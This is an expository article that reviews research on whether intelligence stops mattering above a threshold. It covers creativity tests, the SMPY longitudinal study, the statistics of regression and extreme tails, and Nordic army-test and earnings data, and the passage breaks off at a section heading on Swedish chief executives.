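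The Hong Kong study does not have this problem, because its students had an average IQ of about 120. It measured creativity by how many uses for an everyday object each student could think of. A model with a bend at an IQ of 120 did worse than a straight line on the criterion the researchers used, which penalises unnecessary complexity. A model with a bend at 102 did better than the straight line, but only by about 2 points, and the researchers treat 6 to 10 as strong evidence. However, a separate significance test also supported the bend at 102.

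Below an IQ of 102, ten more points were associated with about one more idea. Above 102, they were associated with about 0.3 more. The average student had between 11 and 12 ideas. The gain above 102 was small but statistically significant, so the gains shrank without reaching a threshold. Even the shrinking is open to doubt. If scores followed the normal curve, only about a tenth of the students were below 102, and poor motivation could have steepened the line there, as Sorjonen and colleagues describe. The bend also moved with age, from about 110 in children under 10 to about 95 in the late teens, which is hard to reconcile with a fixed level of sufficient intelligence. The test also measured only the number of ideas, not their originality.

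IQ only weakly predicts performance on creativity tests at any level. A 2021 meta-analysis by Gerwig and colleagues, which combined 112 studies of more than 34,000 people, found a correlation of 0.25, which means IQ accounts for about 6% of the variation in scores. Much of the argument over thresholds has been about whether this weak relationship becomes slightly weaker above a certain IQ.

### Creative achievement within the top 1%

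A person who can list thirty uses for an umbrella may never invent anything. Jauk and colleagues also measured achievement, by asking people what they had done in eight fields, including literature, science and cooking. They found no threshold for achievement. But a sample of 297 ordinary adults can contain only a few people with IQs above 130, and the scoring gave high marks for modest successes, such as selling a few pieces of craft work.

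Lubinski and Benbow argue that most earlier research could not have detected differences in achievement among the most intelligent people. They say a fair test needs an ability measure with a high ceiling, a large sample, several outcomes rare enough to distinguish the outstanding from the merely successful, and enough years for people to achieve them.

The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth meets these conditions. Lubinski and Benbow describe how researchers divided more than 2,300 of its members, all in the top 1% of ability, into quarters by their combined mathematical and verbal SAT scores at age 13. More than 25 years later, the researchers compared how many in each quarter had earned a doctorate, published in a scientific or literary journal, obtained a patent, or reached the top 5% of American incomes. The bottom quarter achieved these things at well above the national rates,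 and the top quarter did so at much higher rates still.

If an IQ of 120 were enough, the quarters would not have differed much in how well they did, because everyone in them was above it. According to Lubinski, twelve-year-olds who match the average college-bound school leaver on the SAT earn doctorates at 10 times the base rate, and those who match the top 5% of school leavers do so at 20 times the base rate.

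*Ability Differences Among People Who Have Commensurate Degrees Matter for Scientific Creativity* (Park and colleagues, 2008) grouped 1,586 people from the top 1% by highest degree (bachelor's, master's or doctorate) to test whether high scorers have more publications and patents simply because they earn more degrees. Within every group, people with higher mathematics scores at 13 were more likely to have a patent or a scientific publication. According to Lubinski, the pattern also held when the researchers took the prestige of the university into account.

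The higher scorers did better even though comparing people with the same degree probably understates how much ability matters. Someone who earns a doctorate with a lower score is likely to have had more of something else, such as persistence, which would also help with patents.

A better objection is that mathematical ability affects which field people enter. *Beyond the Threshold Hypothesis*, a review of the same project, concludes that the level of ability predicts how much people achieve, and the pattern of abilities predicts in which field. Lubinski and Benbow report that people with mathematical and spatial strengths tend to go into science and engineering, which produce most patents. Park and colleagues matched people on degrees, but a bachelor's degree in engineering offers more opportunities to patent than one in history, so some of the difference they found may reflect the choice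 of work. This objection is weaker against the comparison by quarters, which also used verbal scores and included doctorates, literary publications and income.

Accelerated schooling may also have contributed to the participants' success, according to the writer Erik Hoel, whom a commenter quotes under Stewart-Williams's essay. In one study from this project, 95% of the participants had used some form of it. This is a bigger problem for comparisons with the general population than for comparisons within the group, because something nearly everyone received cannot by itself explain why some did better. But the highest scorers may have received more of it or made better use of it, and the comparison by quarters cannot rule that out.

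The results show that achievement keeps rising with test scores well beyond an IQ of 120, and that members of the top 1 in 10,000 achieved more than typical members of the top 1%. They do not establish how much ability contributed to the difference between quarters. Nobody knows whether the pattern of rising achievement continues at abilities too high for the SAT to measure.

The average may also hide differences between people. *A conditional threshold hypothesis for creative achievement* proposes that the relationship between intelligence and creative achievement depends on other traits, particularly openness, which includes curiosity and a taste for new ideas. Weiss and colleagues are wary of this version because each added condition gives researchers another way to find the result they hoped for.

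### Is there a "good enough" level for life in general?

Gladwell's claim covers more than patents and journal articles. *Can You Ever Be Too Smart for Your Own Good?* (Brown, Wai and Chabris, 2021) tested it with data on 48,558 people from four long-term studies that represented the general population of the United States or Britain. It compared ability in youth with later outcomes including education, income, health and well-being.

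Brown and colleagues found no level above which higher ability stopped making a difference or became a disadvantage. For most outcomes, the relation was either a straight upward line or too weak to matter. Ability explained between 0.2% and about 26% of the variation between people, depending on the outcome. Allowing the line to curve explained only another 0.1% on average, and most of the curves that did appear were tiny or did not recur in other groups.

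This is strong evidence about the range of ability where most people are, but weaker evidence about the top. Suppose an outcome rises by 0.4 SD for each SD of ability up to an IQ of 130, then stops rising. Only 2.3% of people are above 130, so a model that captured the plateau perfectly would explain less than 0.1% more of the variation than a straight line. An average improvement of 0.1% is therefore no evidence against such a plateau. If the outcome stopped rising at 120 instead, the improvement would be about 0.4%, which researchers should be able to detect in samples of this size. The findings count against Gladwell's threshold of 120, at least for outcomes that depend strongly on ability, but they could not rule out a threshold at 130 or 140. The comparison by quarters covers that higher range, but for a narrower set of outcomes.

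Arneson, Sackett and Beatty (2011), in *Ability-Performance Relationships in Education and Employment Settings*, used four large data sets to test whether the relationship between ability and performance flattens at high ability. The Association for Psychological Science's *Can Aptitude Tests Really Predict Your Performance?* describes the largest as SAT scores and first-year grades for more than 150,000 students at 110 colleges. Another covered more than 5,000 soldiers whom the US Army tested and later evaluated on job performance. The other two linked school tests to college grades.

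Performance rose with ability throughout the range in all four, and the relation was commonly stronger at the top than at the bottom, the opposite of what the "good enough" view predicts. This is especially striking for grades, which are capped. But good grades and competent soldiering are much smaller achievements than fame or high office. A threshold could also exist in some occupations and not in others. The claims that average ability levels off among the best-paid, or that leaders can be too clever for their followers, need separate evidence.

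### Large ratios and small probabilities

A higher score may still make no visible difference to most of the people who have one. Lubinski and Benbow report the gaps between the top and bottom quarters as odds ratios, which compare the odds of an outcome in two groups. The odds are the number of people who achieve the outcome divided by the number who do not. When an outcome is rare, a large odds ratio can correspond to a small difference in probability.

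Patents are a good example. Lubinski and Benbow describe 563 members of the study, also in the top 1%, whom the researchers followed to age 48. By then 65 of them (11.5%) held a patent, compared with about 1% of the general population. Suppose, for illustration, that 6% of the lowest-scoring quarter of this group and 17% of the highest-scoring quarter held one. The top quarter's odds of holding a patent would be 3.2 times the bottom quarter's (17 to 83 against 6 to 94), and a critic of the threshold hypothesis could fairly cite that ratio. But 83 of every hundred people in the top quarter would have no patent, and there would be only 11 more patent holders per hundred than in the bottom quarter.

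## Why do the highest scorers so rarely achieve the most?

Even if every additional IQ point helps, the most intelligent people will seldom be the most successful. This is a statistical effect that occurs whenever intelligence is only one of several things that affect an outcome. Lewis (2014) set out the argument in *Why the tails come apart*, an essay for the online forum LessWrong. The tails are the extreme ends of a distribution.

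### Several causes and very few people

Lewis notes that the average player in the NBA, the top American basketball league, is about 6 feet 7 inches tall, but many thousands of taller American men do not play in it. Elite tennis players serve very fast, yet the players with the fastest serves on record were not the best of their time. Lewis thinks intelligence and wealth follow the same pattern. Bill Gates was once the richest person in America, but if he is 4 SD above the mean in intelligence, which is only a guess, he was only among its smartest tens of thousands.

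One possible reason is that too much of a good quality does harm. Very tall athletes, for example, may be less agile. Lewis expects such trade-offs to be common but doubts that they could explain a pattern found in so many unrelated fields. There is little sign of such a trade-off for intelligence, since Brown and colleagues found no level above which ability became a disadvantage.

Lewis's own explanation doesn't require a trade-off between intelligence and conscientiousness. Suppose wealth depends only on these two traits, which count equally and are unrelated. Suppose also that ten people are 4 SD above the mean in intelligence. Their average conscientiousness will be about the same as everyone else's, and because there are so few of them, probably none will be even 2 SD above the mean in it. The same population would have around 500 people at about 3 SD in intelligence, and roughly 11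 of them would be at least 2 SD above the mean in conscientiousness.

The ten are richer on average, but the richest person usually comes from the 500, as adding the two scores shows. According to *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*, an online essay on the highest values in random samples, the highest of ten people is on average 1.54 SD above the mean, so the most conscientious of the ten would have a total of about 5.5. The most conscientious of the 500 would be about 3 SD above the mean, for a total of about 6.

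On a graph with intelligence along the bottom and wealth up the side, such a population forms a tilted ellipse of points. The most intelligent person is the point furthest to the right, but the richest person, the highest point, is someone else. A weaker correlation makes the ellipse rounder and moves these two points further apart. A reader commenting on *Why the tails come apart* made the fair objection that the ellipse only restates the pattern. The other causes of wealth and the small number of people at the extreme explain it.

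The chance that the same person ranks first in both intelligence and achievement shrinks quickly as a group grows. For two people and a correlation of 0.5, *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* puts it at two in three. An even chance requires a correlation of about 0.78 in a group of 10 and 0.91 in a group of 100. Among a million people, it is nearly impossible for one person to rank first in both, even at a correlation of 0.95. The most intelligent person in a country would almost certainly not be the most accomplished even if intelligence mattered enormously, so this mismatch doesn't show that intelligence matters little.

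### Regression to the mean

Regression to the mean, which probably lowered the Hunter pupils' scores by adulthood, occurs with any two imperfectly correlated measures, such as ability and success, and not only with repeated tests. Lewis treats the separation of the tails as the same phenomenon, and mathematically it is. But regression to the mean describes how well very intelligent people do on average, while the separation of the tails is about which individuals end up at the very top.

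If ability and outcome follow the normal curve together, with a correlation of r, one equation describes both:

outcome = r × ability + √(1 − r²) × everything else

Each term is a number of SDs from the mean, and "everything else" stands for all influences unrelated to ability. The square root keeps the SD of outcomes at 1, because the squares of the two weights, r² and 1 − r², add up to 1. People with ability a have an average outcome of r × a, and their outcomes vary around it with an SD of √(1 − r²).

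With r = 0.5, people 4 SD above the mean in ability are on average 2 SD above it in outcome. About one person in 31,600 has such high ability, but one in 44 does that well. (Lewis gives this example for an "R-square" of 0.5, which is a slip. R-square is the square of r, so an R-square of 0.5 means an r of 0.71 and an average outcome of 2.8 SD.)

Likewise, people 4 SD above the mean in outcome average only 2 SD above it in ability. In this equation, every additional SD of ability raises the average outcome by the same amount, so neither result means that ability stops helping at high levels.

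### An example with a correlation of 0.4

Jay Zagorsky (2007) tracked 7,403 Americans for 25 years and found that their intelligence scores correlated at 0.30 with later income. The example below uses a slightly stronger correlation of 0.4.

If IQ and outcomes correlate at 0.4, someone with an IQ of 145 is about 20 times as likely as someone of average IQ to reach the top 1% of outcomes, but still has about an 89% chance of missing it. The top 1% starts 2.33 SD above the mean. An IQ of 145 is 3 SD above the mean, so this person's expected outcome is 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 SD, and other factors have to supply the remaining 1.13 SD. Among people with the same IQ, outcomes have a smaller SD of √(1 − 0.16), or about 0.92, so this person has to finish 1.23 of these smaller SDs above the expected outcome. That happens about 11% of the time. Someone of average IQ has to finish 2.54 of them above the expected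 outcome, which happens about 0.6% of the time.

In a population of one million, 10,000 people are in the top 1%. The equation gives their distribution:

| Ability | People | Number in the top 1% of outcomes | Chance of being there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below average | 500,000 | 1,243 | 0.25% |
| 0 to +1 SD (IQ 100–115) | 341,300 | 3,475 | 1.0% |
| +1 to +2 SD (IQ 115–130) | 135,900 | 3,722 | 2.7% |
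| +2 to +3 SD (IQ 130–145) | 21,400 | 1,376 | 6.4% |
| Above +3 SD (IQ over 145) | 1,350 | 184 | 14% |

In this example, the chance of success rises with every step in ability, but very high scorers are so rare in the population that they make up few of the successful. The 10,000 successful people have an average ability of only 1.07 SD above the mean, an IQ of about 116. Fewer than 2% of them have IQs above 145, and nearly seven times as many are below average in ability. Anyone who studied only these people might wrongly conclude that being fairly bright helps but that further intelligence doesn't.

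The result does not depend much on assuming a correlation of 0.4. At 0.3, the person with an IQ of 145 has about a 7% chance of reaching the top 1%, and the average IQ in that group is 112. At 0.7, a much stronger correlation than Zagorsky found, the chance is 38% and the average is 128.

Ability would also seem to matter less among the successful than in general. In the example, range restriction alone lowers its correlation with outcome from 0.4 in the whole population to about 0.13 within the top 1%. Kell and Wai, in *Right-Tail Range Restriction*, describe a related problem. They argue that researchers who find no link between ability and skill among experts have often been misled by samples with too few people from the far end of the distribution for a link to show.

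### What average ability should look like among top earners

Researchers can also sort people by success and plot the average ability at each level. If the equation holds, the average ability at a given percentile of outcome is r times the number of SDs that this percentile lies above the mean. For r = 0.4:

| Percentile of outcome | Average ability | IQ |
|---|---|---|
| 50th | 0 | 100 |
| 75th | +0.27 SD | 104 |
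| 90th | +0.51 SD | 108 |
| 95th | +0.66 SD | 110 |
| 99th | +0.93 SD | 114 |
| 99.9th | +1.24 SD | 119 |

The curve of average IQ against outcome percentile gets steeper towards the top. Average IQ rises by 0.15 points between the 50th and 51st percentiles, and by about 1.6 between the 98th and 99th. This is because moving up one percentile near the top means a much larger improvement in outcome than it does in the middle, where people's outcomes are close together.

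If gains are steady, we would expect low average ability among the best-paid. But a plateau, where average ability stops rising over the top percentiles, would depart from the equation and need another explanation. Keuschnigg and colleagues report a plateau in Sweden, whereas Terviö finds that the Finnish curve steepens.

The shape of the curve depends on whether income is plotted in euros or percentiles. Incomes are very unequal, and a common approximation is that moving up by one SD multiplies income by a fixed factor. Average ability then rises by the same amount with each doubling of income, so it rises as much between €50,000 and €100,000 as between €500,000 and €1 million. The same people would produce a curve that flattens on a graph in euros and steepens on a graph in percentiles.

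### A simulation in which luck decides

"Everything else" could be conscientiousness, as in Lewis's example, but it could equally be luck. *Talent vs Luck* (Pluchino, Biondo and Rapisarda, 2018) simulated the careers of 1,000 people whose talent was normally distributed (mean 0.6, SD 0.1). Each person started with 10 units of capital and met random events over 40 years. An unlucky event halved a person's capital, while a lucky one doubled it if they took advantage of it, which they did with a probability equal to their talent.

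In a typical run, the 20 richest people ended up with 44% of the capital. The richest person had 2,560 units and a talent of 0.61, barely above average. The most talented person, at 0.89, finished with less than one unit. Over 10,000 runs, the winners had an average talent of 0.667, about two-thirds of a standard deviation above the mean.

In a simulation by Pluchino and colleagues, more talented people are generally more likely to come first. The researchers nevertheless conclude that luck matters more than talent for reaching the very top, because the winners' talents form a bell curve centred on 0.667. If talent were the main cause of success, they argue, the curve would keep rising with talent. But the curve depends partly on how many people there were at each level of talent. To find a person's chance of winning, one has to divide the number of winners at each level by the number of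 people at that level. Using the two curves in the paper, someone with a talent of 0.8 is about three times as likely to come first as someone with 0.6. The chance keeps rising until about 0.95, and hardly anyone in the simulation is more talented than that.

In 100 runs of their simulation, Pluchino and colleagues found that the most talented people finished with 63 units on average, compared with 33 for people of average talent. They acknowledge that a talented individual has better prospects, and that moderately gifted people fill the top places because there are so many more of them.

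The simulation shows that luck can produce great inequality among people of similar talent. It can't be used to measure how much luck matters in real careers, because the researchers chose its rules. For example, talent does nothing to prevent bad luck in the simulation, and a person with a talent of 0.7 takes advantage of lucky events only a sixth more often than a person with a talent of 0.6.

### Skewed outcomes

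The equation assumes that outcomes follow a normal curve, but many kinds of success are far more unequal. Daniel and Todd report in *How much does performance differ between people?* that the top 0.5% of companies funded by Y Combinator, an American start-up investor, account for more than two-thirds of the value of all its companies.

Inequality of this kind need not affect the percentile calculations, which depend only on rank, but it makes correlations with money misleading. For the top 0.5% to hold about two-thirds of the value, each SD of success has to multiply a company's value by about 20. Suppose, for illustration, that founders' ability correlates at 0.4 with success measured in SDs. A founder 3 SD above the mean in ability would be expected to do 1.2 SD better than an average one, so the typical company started by such a founder would be about 36 times as valuable. But the correlation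 between ability and value in dollars would be only about 0.01, because a handful of giant companies dominate the calculation.

A tiny correlation with money is therefore compatible with enormous gains from ability.

### When success breeds success

The equation also assumes that r is the same at every level of ability and that everyone's outcomes are equally unpredictable, but both assumptions may be false. Arneson, Sackett and Beatty, for instance, found that ability often predicted performance better at the top of the range than at the bottom.

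Differences in risk-taking can have the opposite effect. *A normative theory of luck* (Liu and Tsay, 2023) describes a model by the organisation theorist James March in which many firms compete and the winner is likely to be the one with the most variable results, whatever its average. Suppose 1,000 careful firms have an average score of 1 and an SD of 1, and 1,000 gamblers have an average of 0 and an SD of 2. About one careful firm will score above 4, compared with about 23 gamblers, so nearly all the firms at the very top come from the group that does worse on average.

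Early success can also bring later success, a process that sociologists call cumulative advantage or the Matthew effect. *Chance, Persistent Advantage, and the Generative-AI Era in Open-Source Package Careers* (2026) cites a study of research grants by Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt (2018). Applicants who narrowly won a grant later received more than twice as much funding as those who narrowly lost. The two groups were presumably almost equally good, so most of the later gap probably came from winning the first grant.

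In 2012 Jerker Denrell and Chengwei Liu showed that this process can make the most successful people less able, on average, than those just below them. *Keuschnigg et al.: The Plateauing of Cognitive Ability Among Top Earners*, a blog post on the Swedish data, explains their model. Simulated people go through a series of trials, and each success or failure makes the same result more likely in later trials. Highly skilled people succeed often even without this help, so it adds little to their results. Early luck can carry moderately skilled people to the top, and they greatly outnumber the highly skilled. Denrell says that extreme performance indicates strong rich-get-richer dynamics rather than exceptional skill.

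Liu and Tsay give an example from the American music charts, based on 8,297 acts between 1980 and 2008. Acts that reached the top 20 could expect their next single to get no higher than about 40 to 45, while acts that had peaked between 22 and 30 had the best prospects. Ordinary regression to the mean would not explain this reversal, because it would bring the top acts closer to the average but leave them ahead. The result is weaker evidence about talent, since a next single's position also depends on fashion and marketing.

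Repeated rounds of promotion might have a similar effect. In *When More Selection is Worse*, Denrell, Liu and Le Mens use a simple model to show that the average skill of the people who survive selection may rise at first but eventually fall.

Cumulative advantage can also help the most able people. If a high test score gets a child into a faster class, and the class gets the child into a better university, each step adds to an advantage that began with ability. The correlation between ability and success could then be stronger at the top than the equation predicts. Success in one field can also lead to success in another, as when Arnold Schwarzenegger went from bodybuilding to films and then to the governorship of California. Such careers would be extremely rare if each success were independent of the last.

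Cumulative advantage can therefore raise or lower average ability at the top, depending on what produces the early successes. Even where it creates a plateau, more ability may improve a person's chances. In Denrell and Liu's model, the most skilled people still do very well, but they are too few to raise the average at the top.

### Why is the correlation not higher?

All of these calculations start from a value of r. They show what follows if r is 0.4, but not why it is 0.4 instead of 0.2 or 0.8. The scatter plot could look the same whether the rest of the variation in achievement came from drive, luck, family money, health or people's choices. Some very able people may never try to run a company, and the equation doesn't distinguish them from people who tried and failed.

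Imperfect tests account for some of the gap. Suppose Wechsler scores correlated at 0.56 with some outcome, and the Norwegian army's test predicted that outcome only through what it shares with the Wechsler. Since the two tests correlate at 0.72, the army's scores would correlate with the outcome at 0.56 × 0.72, or about 0.40. Part of "everything else" would then be intelligence that the army's test didn't measure.

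Studies that follow people over many years do not settle the question either. *Chance, Persistent Advantage, and the Generative-AI Era in Open-Source Package Careers* describes a model by Sinatra and colleagues (2016), in which the impact of each of a scientist's papers is luck multiplied by a stable personal factor. The model reproduced the pattern of impact in about 2,900 physics careers. The paper warns against equating this personal factor with ability. One critic argues that the factor reflects how well scientists promote their work more than how good the work is.

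The correlation can also overstate the effect of ability. If wealthy parents raise both a child's test scores and the child's later income, some of the correlation is due to the parents. The correlation can also change even if people's ability doesn't. Between Terman's study and SMPY, for example, a high score became a much better predictor of a doctorate for women, most likely because they had more opportunities.

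## Do the highest earners score highest on intelligence tests?

If success rises steadily with ability, average ability should rise fastest among the best-paid, as the equation in the previous section shows. Researchers in the Nordic countries can check this by matching army test scores with official earnings records, which include the top earners surveys tend to miss. The results from Finland and Norway fit the prediction, but those from Sweden do not, and it is still unclear why.

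### The Swedish plateau

Keuschnigg and colleagues studied 59,387 Swedish men who had taken the army's test at 18 or 19. *Cognitive Ability and the Demand for Redistribution* describes the test as four sets of 40 questions, one each on logic, vocabulary, technical understanding and folding metal shapes. The army converted the results to a nine-point scale. The researchers averaged each man's annual wages over the 11 years centred on age 40, then calculated the average test score at each level of pay.

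Better-paid men had higher scores over most of the pay range. *More intelligent individuals earn more money overall* (Hedrih, 2023) points out that scores were much the same among the lowest-paid 30 to 40%. Average ability also stopped rising above about €60,000 a year, at about 1 standard deviation above the mean. The top 1% scored slightly lower than the men just below them, although they earned twice as much as the average for the top 2–3% (Linköping University, 2023).

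The dip among the top 1% may not mean much, because that group contains only about 594 men. If their IQs have an SD of 12 points, chance alone could produce a difference of up to about 1.4 points between one percentile and the next. The plateau is harder to dismiss, because with a correlation of 0.4 between ability and pay, average IQ should rise by about eight points between the 90th percentile of earnings and the top 1%. Plotting pay in kronor can flatten a curve artificially, but Terviö notes that the Swedish curve is also flat across the top ten percentiles.

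Some accounts exaggerate the finding. The top 10% of earners did considerably better than average on the test, but the University of Amsterdam (2023) reported in a news item about the study that they did less well than the 90% beneath them.

Keuschnigg and colleagues also rated each man's occupation on an international scale of occupational status. Average ability levelled off among the most prestigious occupations too, though less clearly. They concluded that differences in prestige between accountants, doctors, lawyers, professors, judges and members of parliament are unrelated to cognitive ability. However, everyone in an occupation gets the same rating, so this analysis could not detect any effect of ability on success within a profession.

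Keuschnigg and colleagues had predicted a plateau from earlier research on family background and cumulative advantage. Rich or well-connected parents, for example, can help their children into the best-paid jobs. Thijs Bol, one of the researchers, told the University of Amsterdam that luck "probably plays a major role". He was right to say "probably", because other causes could also produce a plateau.

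Hedrih also quotes a bolder statement from the study, that cognitive ability "ceases to play any role" in the right tail of the wage distribution. This is true only in a narrow sense, because a high IQ could help a man reach the top tenth of earners even if it didn't help him rise further within it. Suppose that IQs in each of the top ten percentiles of earnings follow a normal curve with a mean of 115 and an SD of 12. About 10.6% of the men in each percentile would then have an IQ above 130, compared with 2.3% of all men. A man with an IQ above 130 would be more than four times as likely as the average man to reach the top 10%, and his advantage in reaching the top 1% would be the same.

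### Rising curves in Finland and Norway

Terviö repeated the analysis with Finnish records a few weeks after the Swedish study appeared. The curves for the two countries look very similar below the top tenth of earners, but above that point the Finnish curve gets steeper. The table compares the average test percentile of Finnish men at three levels of earnings with what the equation predicts for a correlation of 0.4.

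| Position in earnings | Average test percentile, Finland | Prediction for a correlation of 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 80th percentile | 60 | 60 |
| 90th percentile | 68 | 65 |
| Top 1% | 80 | 78 |

The match is close, considering that 0.4 was only an example, but it does not extend to the lower end, where average ability hardly changes until about the 40th percentile of earnings. Terviö suspects that some men near the bottom have very low recorded earnings for reasons unrelated to ability, such as living abroad without having officially moved.

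Terviö also plots the reverse, earnings against ability. The average earnings percentile rises in almost a straight line between the 15th and 90th percentiles of ability, and slightly faster above that. The equation also predicts this pattern, so the steeper rise at the top isn't evidence of increasing returns to ability.

Each year, the Finnish data list everyone in the top 1% of wages at the median wage for that group, a practice called top-coding. This affects almost 90% of the annual wages of the best-paid 1% of men. Terviö therefore could not have seen a decline in ability among the very richest. But top-coding would, if anything, weaken the link between ability and earnings near the top, so it is unlikely to have created the rise.

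*Steeper at the Top* (Bratsberg, Rogeberg and Terviö, 2024), a larger follow-up, used records of more than 350,000 men in each of Finland and Norway. In both countries, the top 1% of earners scored about 1 SD higher on average than men with median earnings, who scored about 0.5 SD higher than the lowest-paid 1%. The curve was steepest at the top, whether the researchers plotted ability against earnings or earnings against ability.

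Bratsberg and colleagues also found that scores varied much less among top earners. Men with the lowest scores were almost absent from the top, but some men with high scores earned very little. This pattern resembles Guilford's triangle for IQ and creativity. Some of the high scorers with low earnings may only appear poor, for the reasons Terviö gives, but such errors would not explain why low scorers are almost absent from the top.

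### Why might Sweden be different?

The Swedish study and Terviö's Finnish note differ in several ways that might matter. The Swedish birth years below are estimates based on when the army tested the men.

| | Sweden | Finland |
|---|---|---|
| Men studied | 59,387 | about 336,000 with complete earnings records |
| Years of birth | about 1952–59, or 1961 and later | 1962–74 |
| Ages at which earnings count | 11 years around age 40 | 35–45 |
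| Definition of earnings | wages | wages and business income, top-coded |
| Test | four parts, taken before military service | three parts, taken in the first weeks of service |
| Test scale | nine categories | nine categories and a finer score |
| Share of men tested | about 94% | about 80% |

The coarse scale is not the cause. Terviö found almost the same shape with the nine categories as with the finer score. The Norwegian curve rises even though Norway's army also reports scores in only nine categories.

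Missing test scores are not a convincing explanation either. The Finnish records lack scores for about 15% of top earners, mostly men who did not do military service. Among the top 1% of earners, the men who did serve scored at the 80th percentile on average. Including the missing men would lower that average to the 68th percentile, the average for men at the 90th percentile of earnings, only if every one of them scored at the very bottom of the test distribution.

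The definition of earnings is a more likely explanation. Neither study counts capital income, such as dividends, which business owners can often take instead of salary. If the most able Swedish owners took less of their income as salary, they would drop out of the top wage groups and the curve would flatten. Terviö found that leaving out business income made little difference in Finland, but Swedish owners may have behaved differently.

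Terviö also wonders whether the Swedes who later earned the most made less effort on the test. Low effort adds noise to the scores, but to explain why the two countries' results differ, it would have to be more common among future top earners in Sweden than in Finland. Wahlkrantz and Melin describe a study from Denmark that provides some indirect evidence against this. It found that less motivated men generally did better on the army's test than more motivated ones, though it doesn't show how well the less motivated men would have done if they had tried harder.

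The blog post *IQ & Income* suggests that the Swedish result differs from the Finnish and Norwegian ones because the Finnish and Norwegian men were further into their careers. It cites the Swedish study's graphs of earnings 2, 10 and 20 years after men started work. After 10 years, average ability is roughly flat across the top four percentiles of earnings. After 20 years, it still seems to rise there, although more slowly than below the 90th percentile. Age alone can't explain the difference between the countries, because the main Swedish result also uses earnings from around age 40.

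However, some of the Swedish men may have started work unusually late. Everyone in the sample entered the workforce between 1991 and 2003, but the army had tested some of them between 1971 and 1977. Even the youngest of that group were about 32 in 1991, so at 40 they would have had at most eight or nine years of recorded work. The sample is also surprisingly small. Sweden has almost twice as many people as Finland, yet the Finnish study has more than five times as many men with complete records. If late starters make up a large part of the Swedish sample, the plateau might partly reflect who was sampled. It is unclear how many there were or whether they changed the curve.

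It may also be that pay at the top really does depend less on ability in Sweden. Family connections and early luck would then have to matter more there than in Finland and Norway, which are similar countries where both presumably help people too. Terviö could not think of a mechanism for such a difference. Until someone analyses the records from all three countries with the same rules, the Swedish plateau is best treated as an unexplained exception and as weak evidence that ability stops mattering among high earners in general.

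### Different slopes, similar levels

The disagreement is smaller than it looks. If ability in Sweden levelled off at the average for Finnish earners at the 90th percentile of pay, the best-paid 1% in the two countries would differ by about six IQ points. If pay followed ability perfectly, the best-paid 1% would have an average IQ of about 140. Their actual average in all three countries is around 115 or a little lower, a score that about one man in six exceeds.

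Even the Swedish figure of 1 SD depends on the baseline it is measured from. *IQ & Income* reports that the men in the sample averaged 5.45 on the nine-point scale, with an SD of 1.98, and that none of the top percentiles averaged much above 7. A score of 7 is 1 SD above the scale's official midpoint of 5 but only about 0.8 SD above the sample's average. This probably explains why Keuschnigg and colleagues put the plateau at 1 SD in their summary but at "under a standard deviation above the mean" in the passage that Hedrih quotes.

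Neither result supports the popular idea that the best-paid people are exceptionally intelligent. The blog post *IQ matters more at the very top* links the Finnish and Norwegian results to a claim in the book *Talent* that the very top performers in virtually any field are extremely smart. That may be true of some fields, but the best-paid people's average score was 1 SD above the median earner's, which is well short of extreme. In Terviö's data, only 29% of the best-paid 1% were in the top category of the army test, even though rising scores had made that category larger than the army intended.

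The top earners' average intelligence score would look much the same whether their pay was fair or unfair, since other useful qualities could account for the pay that intelligence doesn't explain. Terviö found that scores on the Finnish army's personality test, which covers traits such as self-confidence and the wish to lead, rise with earnings in almost the same way as cognitive scores. The two scores correlate at only 0.41, so the similarity isn't just due to the same men doing well on both tests.

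### When pay rises and talent does not

High pay can also reflect the industry someone works in. Böhm, Metzger and Strömberg (2018) report in *Since You're So Rich, You Must Be Really Smart* that average earnings in finance rose from 110% of the private-sector average in the mid-1980s to 170% in 2014, in both Sweden and the United States. The increase was larger among the highest earners. In Sweden in 1990, the best-paid 1% of finance workers earned about 1.5 times as much as the best-paid 1% elsewhere, and by 2014 they earned more than 2.5 times as much.

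One explanation is that talent had become more valuable in finance. New technology and global markets let a skilled fund manager handle far more money than before, so a small advantage in skill can be worth a great deal. If this caused the rise, banks should have competed harder for talented people, and their staff should have become more talented.

Böhm and colleagues measured talent using Swedish army scores for cognitive and non-cognitive ability, and used school records to estimate it for women. Finance workers were more talented than the average worker, but their talent did not increase between 1990 and 2014, either on average or at the top. Workers in law, consulting, accounting and information technology were more talented than finance workers but earned less.

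The extra pay in finance also grew no faster for the most talented employees than for others. It grew even for people who stayed with the same firm, so firms replacing staff with better-paid newcomers can't fully explain it. Relative pay increased in almost all of the 30 most common occupations in finance, including secretaries and doorkeepers, whose work requires little financial skill. Working hours had not increased, and too few people emigrated to have hidden a rise in talent.

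Böhm and colleagues conclude that finance workers increasingly received rents, which are pay above what it would take to get someone to do the job. Banks may have made excess profits and shared them with their employees. The researchers can't rule out that some unmeasured skill became more valuable, but that skill would have to be unrelated to any of the abilities they measured, and their comparisons of the same people over time would have to have missed its growing value.

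Differences between industries weaken the link between ability and pay. A man of moderate ability who joins a bank can earn more than a more able man who joins a law firm, and the difference may have little to do with how much either produces. This could help explain why the average ability of top earners is modest. It explains the Swedish plateau less well, because finance pay also rose in many other developed countries.

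### What wages leave out

Wages are useful as a measure of achievement because they have a true zero, nearly everyone with a job earns them, and official records cover the whole range. But they measure what employers pay, which can be quite different from what people accomplish. A scientist whose discovery makes other people rich may earn an ordinary salary. Bernstein, Lubinski and Benbow's standard for gifted adolescents counts a full professor at a research-intensive university as eminent, yet many professors earn less than people in routine finance jobs.

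People also differ in how much they want money. Big Think suggests that very able Swedes who already earn a good salary may prefer more time with friends and family, in keeping with *lagom*, a Swedish ideal of balance and moderation. It also cites the Swedish researchers' point that the most cognitively demanding jobs do not necessarily pay the most. If many of the most able people choose research over banking, average ability among top earners will be lower, even if their ability would have helped them earn more in banking.

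These choices could make ability seem less important for achievement than it is. In Finnish patent records, for instance, the share of men who become inventors keeps rising with their test scores. Rents and family connections can make ability seem more important than it is, if high scorers are more likely to get into industries that overpay everyone.

The gap between wages and achievement is probably widest among people who start companies. A founder who takes a small salary while the company grows to be worth billions would appear in the Swedish data as a modest earner.

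## How intelligent are chief executives and politicians, and why not more so?

Looking at job titles instead of wages gives a different view of who reaches the top. Sweden again has the most useful records, because researchers can link the army's test results to company registers and election lists. The linked records show how the men who later ran firms, towns and the country scored at about 18.

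### The scores of Swedish chief executives

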